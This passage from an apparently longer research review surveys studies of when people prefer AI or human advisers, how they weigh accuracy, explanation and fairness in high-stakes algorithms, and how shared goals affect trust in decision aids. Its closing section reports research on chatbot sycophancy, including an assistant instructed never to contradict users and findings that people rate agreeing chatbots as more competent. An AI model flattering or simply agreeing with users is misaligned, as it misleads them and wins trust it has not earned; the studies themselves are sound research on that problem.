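Without the outliers, the three negative averages are close together, which fits a rule in which failing one condition is enough to produce resistance. If each shortcoming added its own amount of resistance, the group with low capability and high need for personalisation would have the lowest average, but it does not in either column. Qin and colleagues also note that a standard interaction test checks whether the effect of one condition depends on the other, whereas their rule predicts which groups have averages above and below zero. If all four averages were negative, there could still be an interaction, but the framework would be wrong.

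The researchers also tested two alternative ways of describing the contexts. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 contexts involved. These ratings resemble Castelo's contrast between objective and subjective tasks, but no combination that used them significantly predicted a preference for AI. In contexts involving little reasoning and much emotion, where Castelo's account implies the strongest aversion, the average was 0.03, though this figure comes from only 13 samples and is very uncertain. When the researchers combined emotion with capability, capability made a large difference and emotion made hardly any. The two accounts may still be compatible, since Castelo and colleagues think objectivity matters because it affects how capable an algorithm seems. Objectivity would then be one of several reasons for thinking an algorithm capable.

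*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a second meta-analysis covering much of the same ground, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer experiments. On average, people showed a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21), but the pattern was unstable. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion has faded over time, especially in judgements of performance and competence, and has come close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in studies with more realistic methods, so part of the aversion may come from how researchers have studied it.

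The two meta-analyses conflict about robots. Qin's team found that people were more favourable to tangible robots than to intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI. Both compare studies that differ in many other ways, so the results could conflict because, for example, one set of studies covered restaurant robots and the other covered driverless vehicles. Such comparisons are weak evidence of what causes aversion. So are comparisons between the four groups in the table, because the researchers did not randomly assign studies to them.

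The decline in aversion is easier to reconcile with the framework. If people now think AI is more competent, they will see it as meeting the capability condition in more contexts. Resistance should then last longest where people want a personalised decision, so the need for personalisation would predict aversion better than it used to.

### Trusting a human adviser whatever the task

In three experiments published in 2022, a team in Berlin found that people trusted human support more than technical support in every context. Participants assessed loan applications in one experiment, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright in another, and estimated the share of orange pixels in pictures of chemical containers in a third. After exclusions, each experiment had between 268 and 281 participants, who made ten decisions with recommendations from an AI, an established decision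 support system or an experienced colleague. The researchers described all three sources as more than 90% reliable. Half of the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation among the ten.

| Average trust (0–100) | Human | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Counting coloured pixels is about as objective, practical and impersonal as a task can be. Castelo's and Qin's accounts both imply that people should have trusted a machine with it at least as much as a colleague, but they trusted the colleague more. The obvious error did not change this. It lowered perceived reliability in all three experiments, but people were no more forgiving of a human's mistake than of a machine's.

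The preferences changed when the researchers asked participants to imagine being affected by the decision themselves. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to have the adviser alone judge their own loan application. The averages were 3.9 for the decision support system, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human. For X-rays, people preferred the decision support system to the human but rated the AI about the same as the human. For the chemical plant, they imagined living near the storage site and preferred the AI to the human. All the averages were below the scale's midpoint of 4, so these preferences mostly reflect which adviser participants disliked least.

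This reversal is awkward for the framework, because being assessed for a loan or an illness is clearly a personal case, and the need for individual attention should have favoured the human. The researchers suggest that people who are being judged want objectivity, consistency and freedom from personal bias. Both ideas could be right if "personalised" covers two wishes. An applicant may want the decision to take account of her unusual circumstances but ignore her accent. She could reasonably prefer a human for the first wish and a machine for the second.

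Which wish is stronger may depend on what she expects to gain. Liu, Häubl and Castelo (2026) report that consumers with weaker applications are less receptive to algorithmic evaluation. This may be because weak applicants hope for an exception that they think only a human will make.

The Berlin experiments also have limits. Each lasted about ten minutes, and the human colleague was only a description on a screen. That colleague was also an expert with knowledge of many earlier cases, whereas the human in some older studies was a novice, so people may have trusted the colleague more for being an expert than for being human. In the loan experiment, the kind of adviser affected people's trust but not how closely they followed the recommendations.

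### What a choice of adviser reveals

All these studies record which source people prefer. Many of the researchers then infer which property people had in mind, and that inference needs separate evidence. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for avoiding an algorithm. A person may believe that it is less able, or she may dislike choosing an algorithm regardless of its ability. A simple way to write this is that she chooses the algorithm if

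b(A) − b(H) > k

Here b(A) and b(H) are how accurate she believes the algorithm and the human to be, and k is how much accuracy she would give up to avoid the algorithm. In an invented example, Ann believes that the human is right 80% of the time and the algorithm 70%, and she has no dislike of algorithms. Ben believes that both are right 80% of the time, but would give up 15 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the algorithm. Both choose the human, but for different reasons. If they learn that the algorithm is right 90% of the time, Ann will switch and Ben will not. Ann's first choice does not show whether she doubted the algorithm's arithmetic or its ability to account for her situation.

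To identify which property people considered, a researcher has to vary it or measure it. The stock index experiment varied what people knew about an algorithm's emotional abilities, and the cake study measured expectations about taste and health separately. The Facebook advert study did neither. In the real-estate study, the goal clearly changed the choice, but the choices alone do not show that participants considered an adviser's feel for experience. They might have chosen an estate agent for local knowledge, such as which neighbourhoods are lively. In the meta-analysis, ratings of capability and personalisation described whole decision contexts, so they show which kinds of situation are associated with aversion, not what each participant considered.

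The Berlin team's measurements suggest that trust may also depend on responsibility, which none of the three contrasts includes. In the loan experiment, participants thought the human, the AI and the decision support system equally reliable, so reliability cannot explain why they trusted the human more. But participants in all three experiments rated the human as taking more responsibility for its actions, with averages of 5.1 for the human and 3.7 for the AI in the loan task. People may trust an adviser partly because somebody will answer for the advice. The researchers did not vary responsibility, so this is only a possible explanation.

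A comparison of sources can also be unfair in ways that have little to do with the task. Some experiments give participants a detailed description of the human's reasoning but only a label for the algorithm. Participants who choose the human may do so because they know more about that adviser.

### Preferences since chatbots became common

Most of the classic experiments asked people to imagine an algorithm that only gave a recommendation. A chatbot discusses a user's circumstances, answers follow-up questions and writes in a sympathetic tone, so people may now think it has the intuition and individual attention they thought machines lacked. Antoniou's preregistered experiment is some evidence that the old pattern has weakened. Participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and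 did not systematically favour the human answers. But the subjective questions were debatable questions about economics rather than matters of taste or personal cases, and participants judged finished answers rather than choosing whom to ask.

Evidence on personal advice is more indirect. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, cites a study titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. If that is right, a wish for individual attention no longer keeps people from using AI for personal matters, though they may still prefer a human, especially when the alternative to AI is too expensive or unavailable. A more direct test would repeat Castelo's comparison of dating with finance using a current assistant, and separately vary whether the assistant knows anything about the user.

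People may also be right to doubt that an automated aid suits them individually, even if such doubts are disappearing. According to *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), agents based on language models make people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. An agent could please most of its users by suggesting what most people like, so someone with unusual tastes would learn little from its average satisfaction score. She would do better to ask it for several recommendations in an area she knows well and see whether they differ from what it suggests to everyone else.

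## Accuracy, explanation and fairness when stakes are high

Most of the recommendations in the consumer experiments could do little harm. The stakes are higher when hospitals, police forces and employers use algorithms to help decide who gets a transplant, which streets to patrol and whom to interview. When researchers ask the public what properties such algorithms should have, the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

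### Rating a property and giving up another to get it

When researchers ask people how important it is that someone can explain an algorithm's decisions, people can answer "extremely important" and say the same about accuracy, fairness and a low price. Researchers can instead ask people to choose between a more accurate algorithm and one that is easier to explain, so that they have to give up some of one property to get more of the other.

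The two methods can give opposite answers even if everybody answers honestly. Suppose that a person values an algorithm as follows:

value = a × accuracy + b × explanation

A person scores an aid's accuracy and explanation from 0 to 1 and gives them weights a and b. In an invented example, a is 10 and b is 2 for a minor decision, while a is 40 and b is 4 for a serious one. She will rate explanation as more important for the serious decision because b has doubled. But she will sacrifice less accuracy for it, because the most she would give up for a full explanation is b ÷ a, which has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10.

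### Seven studies of explanation and accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans each read twenty descriptions of real AI applications and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Participants gave similar ratings whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one, even though a person can still reject a bad recommendation.

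People rated explanation higher when the stakes were high and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as jobs or medical care. Two further surveys, with nationally representative samples in the US and the UK, found the same pattern. In both, people rated explanation about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones. But nearly all the applications that allocated something scarce also had high stakes, so these surveys could not separate the effects of stakes and scarcity.

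The researchers therefore varied stakes and scarcity separately in an experiment with 84 people. Participants read about AI systems that allocated vaccines, prioritised first responders in a hurricane, reviewed insurance claims, made hiring decisions and ranked standby passengers for a flight. Each scenario had four versions. In the vaccine scenario, for example, the stakes depended on how dangerous the flu was, and scarcity on how much vaccine there was. High stakes raised the rated importance of explanation by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Neither effect depended on the other, so people wanted more explanation when something was scarce even if little was at stake. Nussberger and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people ask for explanations to check that an allocation was fair.

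Another 261 people rated the importance of explanation for AI models that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. They rated it only slightly less important for the more accurate models, and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. The 112 people in the first of these studies favoured accuracy on average, and favoured it more when stakes were high or resources were scarce. The same conditions had raised the ratings of explanation.

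In the second study, 1,344 people each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. They again leaned towards accuracy, but the effects of stakes (d = 0.06) and scarcity (d = 0.03) were tiny. Scarcity had no significant effect in a supplementary experiment that did not mention it could vary. High stakes therefore push people towards accuracy, but hardly at all unless they can compare cases side by side. The general lean towards accuracy is better established but still moderate. The published statistics imply that the average position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider. This is surprisingly close, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" would be useless however well somebody could explain it.

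### Why the ratings and the choices are compatible

The results fit the invented example above, in which people give more weight to both accuracy and explanation as the stakes rise, but the weight on accuracy rises more. A patient can want an explanation for her diagnosis far more than for a film recommendation and still prefer a correct diagnosis that nobody can explain to a wrong one she understands.

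The slider also removed one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation, because the researchers told participants how accurate each AI was. A hospital only has an accuracy figure from earlier patients, and it needs some information about how the AI reaches its decisions to judge whether that figure will hold for its own patients. Someone who cares only about accuracy may therefore want an explanation in practice but have no reason to choose one on the slider.

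Nussberger and colleagues raise a related worry about what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", meaning answers gained without understanding. For example, doctors may prescribe a drug that works for unknown reasons and later discover that it is dangerous in combination with another. Participants were most willing to accept such answers when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions in which unforeseen consequences would do the most damage.

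Explanations also help to establish who is responsible. Nussberger and colleagues describe officials who gave Covid-19 vaccines to administrators before frontline health workers and then blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was in fact a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An explanation would have been valuable even if it had not improved accuracy.

Two aspects of the instructions are further reasons for caution about the preference for accuracy. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive. They also described more accurate AI as often less explainable, but this trade-off does not always exist. If an explainable system is just as accurate for a given task, these results give no reason to choose an opaque one.

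### What the person affected can do with an explanation

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much longer to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public. Over five days, jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems organisations should use:

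- system A, which was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation;
- system B, which was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation;
- system C, which was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system, and how many thought it very or fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation.

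| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

Jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy in health care, while most preferred at least a partial explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. High stakes cannot account for this difference, because a court's decision can also ruin a life, and neither can scarcity, because donor kidneys are scarce.

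The jurors' reasons suggest that they considered what each decision was for. They favoured accuracy because it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They favoured explanation where it would help people learn and improve their prospects, or help humans find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to write a better application, and a defendant can use one to dispute a prediction. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and one juror noted evidence that most stroke patients do not ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

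This is some of the better evidence that the purpose of a task, as distinct from its stakes, affects which property people want. But it comes from only four scenarios, which differed in many ways, and from 36 people who had discussed them together, which may have influenced their votes. In the recruitment scenario, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems.

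The jurors' ratings also differ from what Nussberger's results would suggest. Kidney transplants combine high stakes with scarcity, yet only 13 jurors thought an explanation at least fairly important. They had spent days considering the possible downsides of providing explanations, and the question was about explaining the decision to the individual, not about whether anybody could explain it. One group compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came up. That comparison takes the position of the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient whom the system passed over might well want to know why.

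### How a conjoint survey finds the weight of each property

Votes between three fixed systems show which combination of properties people prefer, but not how much each property contributed. In conjoint analysis, a method from market research, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several properties at once, which lets researchers separate the contribution of each.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. In each of 12 choices, respondents picked one of three AI systems for diagnosis or treatment, or rejected all three. The systems differed in six attributes, including how well they performed and how explainable their decisions were.

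The researchers vary the attributes independently, so they can estimate how each one affects the choices. Every level of an attribute gets a number called a part-worth, and the utility V of a system is the sum of its part-worths. A computer then searches for the part-worths that best predict what people chose. In the usual model, the probability of choosing system X over system Y is

P(X) = exp(V(X)) ÷ [exp(V(X)) + exp(V(Y))]

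where exp is the exponential function. The Danish survey gave these part-worths for two of the attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None: −0.84 | Less than a doctor's: −0.27 | Equal to a doctor's: 1.11 |
| Performance | Equal to a doctor's: −0.32 | Somewhat better: 0.05 | Significantly better: 0.27 |

Suppose that system X performs significantly better than a doctor but offers no explanation, while system Y performs and explains as well as a doctor. X scores −0.57 on these two attributes and Y scores 0.79. If the systems are otherwise identical, a respondent with average part-worths would choose Y about 80% of the time.

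An attribute's importance is the gap between its best and worst levels, as a share of the total for all attributes. Whether a doctor or the system had final responsibility for the decision mattered most, at 46.8%. Explanation came next at 27.3%, followed by whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination at 14.8%. Performance accounted for only 6.6%, and the type of decision and the severity of the disease made up the rest.

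An attribute's importance depends on the range of levels in the survey, and performance never fell below a doctor's, so its low importance doesn't show that Danes hardly care whether a diagnosis is right. Suppose the survey had also included systems significantly worse than a doctor, with a part-worth 3 units (an invented figure) below that of a system equal to a doctor. The importance of performance would then have risen from about 7% to about 33% and overtaken explanation, with no change in anyone's preferences. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight, but they left them out because they thought hospitals unlikely to adopt them. Their result therefore means that, once an AI is as good as a doctor, people would rather have an explanation and a responsible doctor than a further improvement in performance.

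### Effectiveness and transparency in Germany

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two conjoint studies with over 3,000 Germans that appear to support the opposite conclusion. In each of ten choices, respondents picked one of two public-sector algorithms or no algorithm. The algorithms differed in cost, transparency, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, and effectiveness, defined as the true positive rate (sensitivity).

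The first study was about algorithms that predicted 5%, 10% or 15% of burglaries. Each percentage point added about 0.15 to an algorithm's utility. Giving the police insight into how the algorithm worked added the same utility as a 4.5-point increase in the percentage of burglaries predicted, so the average respondent would have given up this insight for a larger increase. Respondents preferred having no algorithm to having one that predicted only 5% of burglaries and was neither transparent nor open to stakeholders, but they preferred having such an algorithm if it predicted 10%.

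The second study added algorithms that predicted skin cancer. Transparency was worth about 4 points of effectiveness when the algorithms caught 5% to 15% of cases, and just over 6 points when they caught 85% to 95%. Results were similar for policing and medicine.

König and colleagues conclude that people readily trade away transparency for small gains in effectiveness, but the gains may not be small. An increase from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the number of burglaries the police can anticipate, and an increase from 85% to 91% reduces missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. The survey also gave respondents no information about false alarms, so they could not take into account that an algorithm can catch 95% of skin cancers by sending nearly everyone for extra screening.

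In Germany, "transparency" meant that the organisation using the algorithm understood how it worked or that independent experts had tested it. Neither gives an explanation to the person affected, so transparency also differed from the explanations in the Danish survey. Respondents valued the two forms about equally, even though experts could examine an algorithm far more rigorously. This definition of transparency may be why policing and medicine gave such similar results, unlike the juries' scenarios. Expert inspection serves much the same purpose in both fields, and both algorithms led only to closer monitoring, whereas the jurors considered decisions about individual defendants.

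### When people have nothing to compare

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, found that an algorithm's effectiveness made very little difference to whether people accepted it. Respondents saw algorithms that caught either about 10% or about 90% of cases, then rated their support for using such algorithms in policing or medicine on a scale from 0 to 1. Support was at most 0.03 higher among those who saw the more effective algorithms. The 2,661 respondents appear to be the people from the second conjoint study, because the number, survey panel and experimental groups match.

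Support was also higher among people who cared more about security or health, and among those who trusted the institutions in charge. Going from the lowest to the highest possible score raised predicted support by 0.17 to 0.19 for personal importance and by 0.11 to 0.17 for trust. Technophobia had the strongest association, lowering predicted support by 0.40 to 0.61 over its full range.

Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that such attitudes matter much more than performance. Their comparison overstates the importance of attitudes because it relies on the extremes, where there are few people. Someone one standard deviation above the average in personal importance was only about 0.03 more supportive, which is no more than the effect of performance. The researchers also randomly assigned only performance, so people who trust the police may support predictive policing for other reasons, such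 as their political views. The more striking result is how little support changed between a system that caught 10% of cases and one that caught 90%.

This is probably because respondents did not know what counted as good performance, as Wenzelburger's team also suggests. Nobody saw both ranges, and 10% may sound respectable for predicting burglaries. When respondents compared algorithms side by side in the conjoint task, they responded to differences of five points. Nussberger's participants likewise responded more to stakes and scarcity when they saw every combination. A property can therefore matter a lot when people compare systems but hardly at all when they judge one alone. Citizens who hear that their police force has bought an algorithm are usually judging it alone, so they may have little to go on except its purpose and who is using it.

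The survey also supports the jurors' distinction between health care and criminal justice. People who wanted more transparency from public institutions were less supportive of predictive policing, but no less supportive of predicting skin cancer.

### Fairness and its cost in accuracy

In the Danish survey, testing for discrimination had more than twice the weight of performance. But before anyone can test a system for discrimination, they have to decide what would count as fair. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, compared four definitions:

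- demographic parity, in which the algorithm gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group;
- error parity, in which it is wrong equally often about each group;
- false negative parity, in which it misses the same share of true cases in each group;
- false discovery parity, in which the same share of its positive predictions is wrong in each group.

An algorithm generally cannot satisfy every such definition at once, so somebody has to choose. The researchers expected most people to want equal rates of false positives or false negatives when the task was predicting crime, and equal accuracy when the predictions were medical. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Participants saw the true outcomes for ten imaginary people and two algorithms' predictions, then chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory.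 They did this up to 20 times, and a program picked each comparison to narrow down which definition fitted their choices.

Demographic parity fitted best in both scenarios, contrary to the researchers' expectations. It is the easiest definition to apply, since it only requires counting positive predictions, but it still fitted best when the researchers explained the other definitions and did the calculations for participants. This is evidence against the idea that people look for a different kind of fairness when the purpose of the task changes.

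The experiment does not show that people would want demographic parity if it made an algorithm less accurate. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in one group will develop skin cancer, and 20 of 100 in another. A perfect algorithm flags 40 and 20 people, which violates demographic parity. An algorithm that flags 30 in each group satisfies it, but misses at least ten cancers in the first group and wrongly flags at least ten healthy people in the second, so its accuracy is at most 90%. Participants never faced this choice, because the two algorithms they compared always had the same overall accuracy. They also judged which algorithm was more discriminatory, not which one a hospital should use, and someone could consider the perfect algorithm discriminatory by this definition but still want her doctor to use it.

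Srivastava and colleagues proposed that people care more about accuracy than equality when the stakes are high, for example when predictions affect life expectancy. They used separate survey questions to test this because an experiment that holds accuracy constant cannot do so. The hypothesis resembles Nussberger's finding about explanation, but a person who loses an explanation usually benefits from the added accuracy, whereas giving up equality for accuracy may harm one group and benefit another.

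### From the public to people at work

These surveys are useful for deciding what rules the public would accept for a hospital or a police force. They are a poor guide to how a doctor or police officer will use an algorithm, because most respondents were imagining systems that somebody else would operate. Respondents did not have to check an output under time pressure, justify following it or learn its faults by using it.

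People who use a system at work also need explanations for a different purpose. A patient may want to know why she received a diagnosis, but her doctor needs to know when to overrule the system. The railway signallers in Balfe's study put understanding ahead of reliability because they had to anticipate poor decisions, a reason the public did not have. But professionals do not always put explanation first. In a study cited by Ploug and colleagues, industry experts considering decision support for aircraft turbine maintenance gave performance 61% of the weight, explainability 20% and the effort of introducing the system 19%. As in the Danish survey, these weights depend on the levels of each property that the researchers offered.

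Nussberger and colleagues asked people to imagine being either an affected patient or the agent responsible for the decision, and found no difference between the roles in how much people valued explanation. The experiment was exploratory, and imagining a responsible job is very different from having one. They also cite an experiment closer to actual use, in which people avoided relying on an AI that recommended jokes when it seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. In the slider studies, people leaned less towards accuracy when less was at stake, so people may have avoided the opaque AI partly because a bad joke matters little. The joke experiment does not show whether a doctor would avoid an opaque system that made better diagnoses.

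All of the surveys also took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when few respondents would have talked with an AI system. Nussberger's participants read that an AI was explainable if it was possible to know how it arrived at its decision and to explain this in non-technical terms. A chatbot can now give a fluent, non-technical explanation for almost any answer, whether or not that explanation describes how it produced the answer. A new survey would have to ask separately about knowing how a system reached its decision and being able to explain it in non-technical terms, because a doctor who relies on a plausible but false explanation may be worse off than one who has none.

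## Whether the aid serves the user's ends

A loan comparison website can accurately explain how it ranks loans by cost and still leave out every lender that pays it no commission. A borrower who reads the explanation learns how the ranking works, but she also needs information about the website's purpose to know whose interests it serves.

### Goals, priorities and values

An aid can match its user in its goal, its priorities or its values. Take an app that recommends how much to pay into a pension:

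- It has the same goal as the user if its makers want it to give her a good pension, and a different goal if they want it to sell the bank's own funds.
- It ranks competing goals as she does if it puts safety before growth whenever she would.
- It reasons from the same values if it recommends saving more for the reason she would give, such as not depending on her children in old age.

An app can match a user in one respect and not in another. It could work toward her goal but take risks she dislikes. It could also recommend exactly the amount she had in mind, but because it assumes she wants to leave her children an inheritance. She would agree with that app today but might disagree with it once her children no longer needed the money. An app doesn't hold values as a person does, so its "values" are the considerations it gives as reasons.

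### Driving systems that share the driver's priorities

Research suggests that people are more likely to trust people and institutions whose goals and values resemble their own. In *Trust in smart systems* (2012), Verberne, Ham and Midden tested whether this also holds for machines. They asked participants to rank energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety as driving goals. Participants then read about an adaptive cruise control system, which helps control a car's speed. The system ranked the goals either in the same order as the participant or in the reverse order, and participants trusted it more when its ranking matched theirs.

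A driver who put safety first, however, might have distrusted a system described as putting safety last simply because it sounded dangerous. The team therefore left safety out when they repeated the experiment with 61 people in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 for systems that shared the participant's ranking and 3.95 for systems that reversed it. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, the result would narrowly miss significance (p of about 0.07). Sharing priorities had a clearer effect on how acceptable people found the systems. On a scale from −2 to 2, acceptability averaged 0.58 for systems that shared the participant's ranking and −0.10 for those that reversed it.

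Each participant also rated three versions of the system. Average trust was 4.78 for one that only advised the driver when to brake or accelerate, 4.10 for one that took over and kept the driver informed, and 3.65 for one that took over without informing the driver. The gap between the first and the last is two and a half times the effect of shared priorities. The effect of shared priorities was not reliably larger for systems that took over, although 61 people are too few to rule out that it was.

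Nobody in these experiments drove a car. The descriptions in the second experiment also showed the two rankings together, so participants could easily see whether the rankings matched. Real drivers would usually have to infer a system's priorities from how it brakes and accelerates.

People also respond to similarities that have nothing to do with goals. In another experiment, Verberne and colleagues had a virtual agent copy participants' head movements a few seconds later. Participants could plan each of ten routes themselves or risk leaving it to the agent, and they gave more routes to an agent that copied them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars* describes a later study in which 111 people used a virtual driver called Bob. For half of them, the researchers matched Bob's face, head movements and driving goals to the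 participant's own. Similarity again increased trust, but all three features changed together, so the goals may have contributed nothing.

### A collaborator with the wrong goal

*Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis from Arizona State University, recorded a choice participants made as well as their opinions. The 132 participants played a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points each for profit, the clinic's relationship with patients, and severity of illness. The experimenter told participants to get the highest total they could while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the profit total. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for every point they fell short of that margin.

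After choosing their patients, participants saw the point totals for a selection by a fictitious collaborator, either a human or an automated system. They couldn't see which patients were in it, and could accept it or keep their own. The "aligned" collaborator's selection had the highest total that met the target, while the "misaligned" collaborator's had the same total but missed the target. Of the 66 participants with an aligned collaborator, 39 accepted its selection, compared with none of the 66 with a misaligned one.

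This result is weaker evidence than it looks that people refuse to delegate to an aid with a different goal. Anyone who followed the instructions could reject the misaligned selection as a bad answer without thinking about goals, because the totals showed that the clinic would lose clients. A better test would include a collaborator that has a different goal but happens to recommend a good selection, like the loan website on a day when the best loan also pays commission.

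It is harder to explain why 27 people turned down an aligned collaborator, since its selection was the best possible under the rules. Interviews suggest that some did so because the collaborator shared the experimenter's goals and they had different ones. Of all 132 participants, 42 had adopted goals of their own, and 38 of these put the severity of illness first. Several said that this should always come first in health care. All 38 kept their own selections, losing an average of about 7 of a possible 153 points. Doctors could reject a triage system for the same reason if their hospital bought it to meet its official targets.

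Twenty-four people accepted the aligned human's selection and 15 accepted the aligned automation's. Lee compared these two counts and found no significant difference. But if each collaborator had 33 participants, the acceptance rates were 73% and 45%, and the difference would be significant in a test that included refusals (p of about 0.02). Some participants said they had accepted the human's selection to protect the person's feelings, a reason to delegate that is unrelated to the selection's quality.

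### Telling people what an aid is for

A developer can also state an aid's purpose directly. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, tested the effect of doing so with 209 people in Japan. Each participant judged 50 images with help from an AI. Some decided whether a body was of normal weight or obese, and others had the harder task of deciding whether a face was awake or drowsy. In half of the conditions, participants saw a line on the screen stating that the AI's purpose was to screen for obesity, or to detect fatigue, for healthcare counselling. Some participants also saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer.

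The researchers also varied how people used the AI. Some decided whether to delegate each image to the AI before seeing its answer, while others saw every answer and accepted or rejected it. Stating the AI's purpose raised trust in its competence among people who judged its answers in the easier task, but lowered that trust among people who made delegation decisions in the harder task. Maehigashi's team suggests that people accept a stated purpose when they can see the AI fulfilling it and doubt it otherwise. In the harder task, heat maps lowered trust among people who saw every answer, unless the maps were easy to interpret.

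These results need replication, because the researchers revised their statistical model after the original did not fit the data. In the harder task, people who trusted the AI more used it less. The researchers had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and they suggest that people with more trust may have wanted to teach it. The purpose statement described only the AI's job and not who would profit from the screening, so the experiment cannot show how people react when they learn that an aid serves somebody else.

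### Advice with no answer to check against

Choosing between a promotion and more time with one's children may have no right answer, unlike judging whether a face is drowsy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied such choices by separating agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with its reasons. Their 121 participants, from the US and the UK, completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another, along with replies from three AI advisers.

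In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Someone who ranked caring for others above achievement would have seen these replies:

- The adviser that shared her decision and reasons recommended the party, because being there would show Maya that she cares.
- The adviser that shared only her decision recommended the party, because going would strengthen her reputation.
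- The adviser that shared only her reasons recommended staying at home, because caring for Maya also means not overextending herself.

Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. Later they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing their recommendations, and this time they could also choose no adviser. The last three columns of the table break down only the cases in which they chose one.

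| | No adviser | Decision and reasons | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, after reading the replies | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consulting on a personal task | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consulting on a task that affects others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Drafting a reply to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Acting on a personal task | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
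| Acting on a task that affects others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When choosing whom to ask, people most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. Shared reasons alone cannot explain this, because they made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the favoured decision (31% against 29%). Park's team suggests that people may value an alternative grounded in what they care about. The birthday reply might appeal for this reason, since it lets someone who cares about her friend stay at home with a good conscience.

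Some of the 40% may instead reflect ordinary agreement with the adviser. The researchers inferred each participant's "decision" from the values questionnaire and never asked what she would have done. A participant who values friendship might still have wanted to stay at home, and the only adviser that agreed with her would then have been counted as disagreeing.

For the new tasks, the balance between the fully matching adviser and the one that shared only reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the full match, but neither then had a reliable lead. Where the AI would act alone, choices split almost evenly, and far more people chose no adviser. According to agency theory, a body of work on delegation in organisations, shared goals matter especially when a person cannot fully monitor whoever acts for her, so the fully matching adviser should have had its biggest lead in these tasks.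 All the tasks were hypothetical, and people might choose more carefully if an adviser were really going to send their apology.

### Agreement and warmth

A chatbot may seem to share a user's values when it is only agreeing with her. Researchers call this sycophancy and study it by giving chatbots different instructions. In one condition, for example, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) instructed an assistant never to contradict the user and to back down whenever she objected.

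*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows that people also think a chatbot is more competent when it agrees with them. Participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. They trusted the sycophantic model's capability and reliability more, as well as its morality and integrity.

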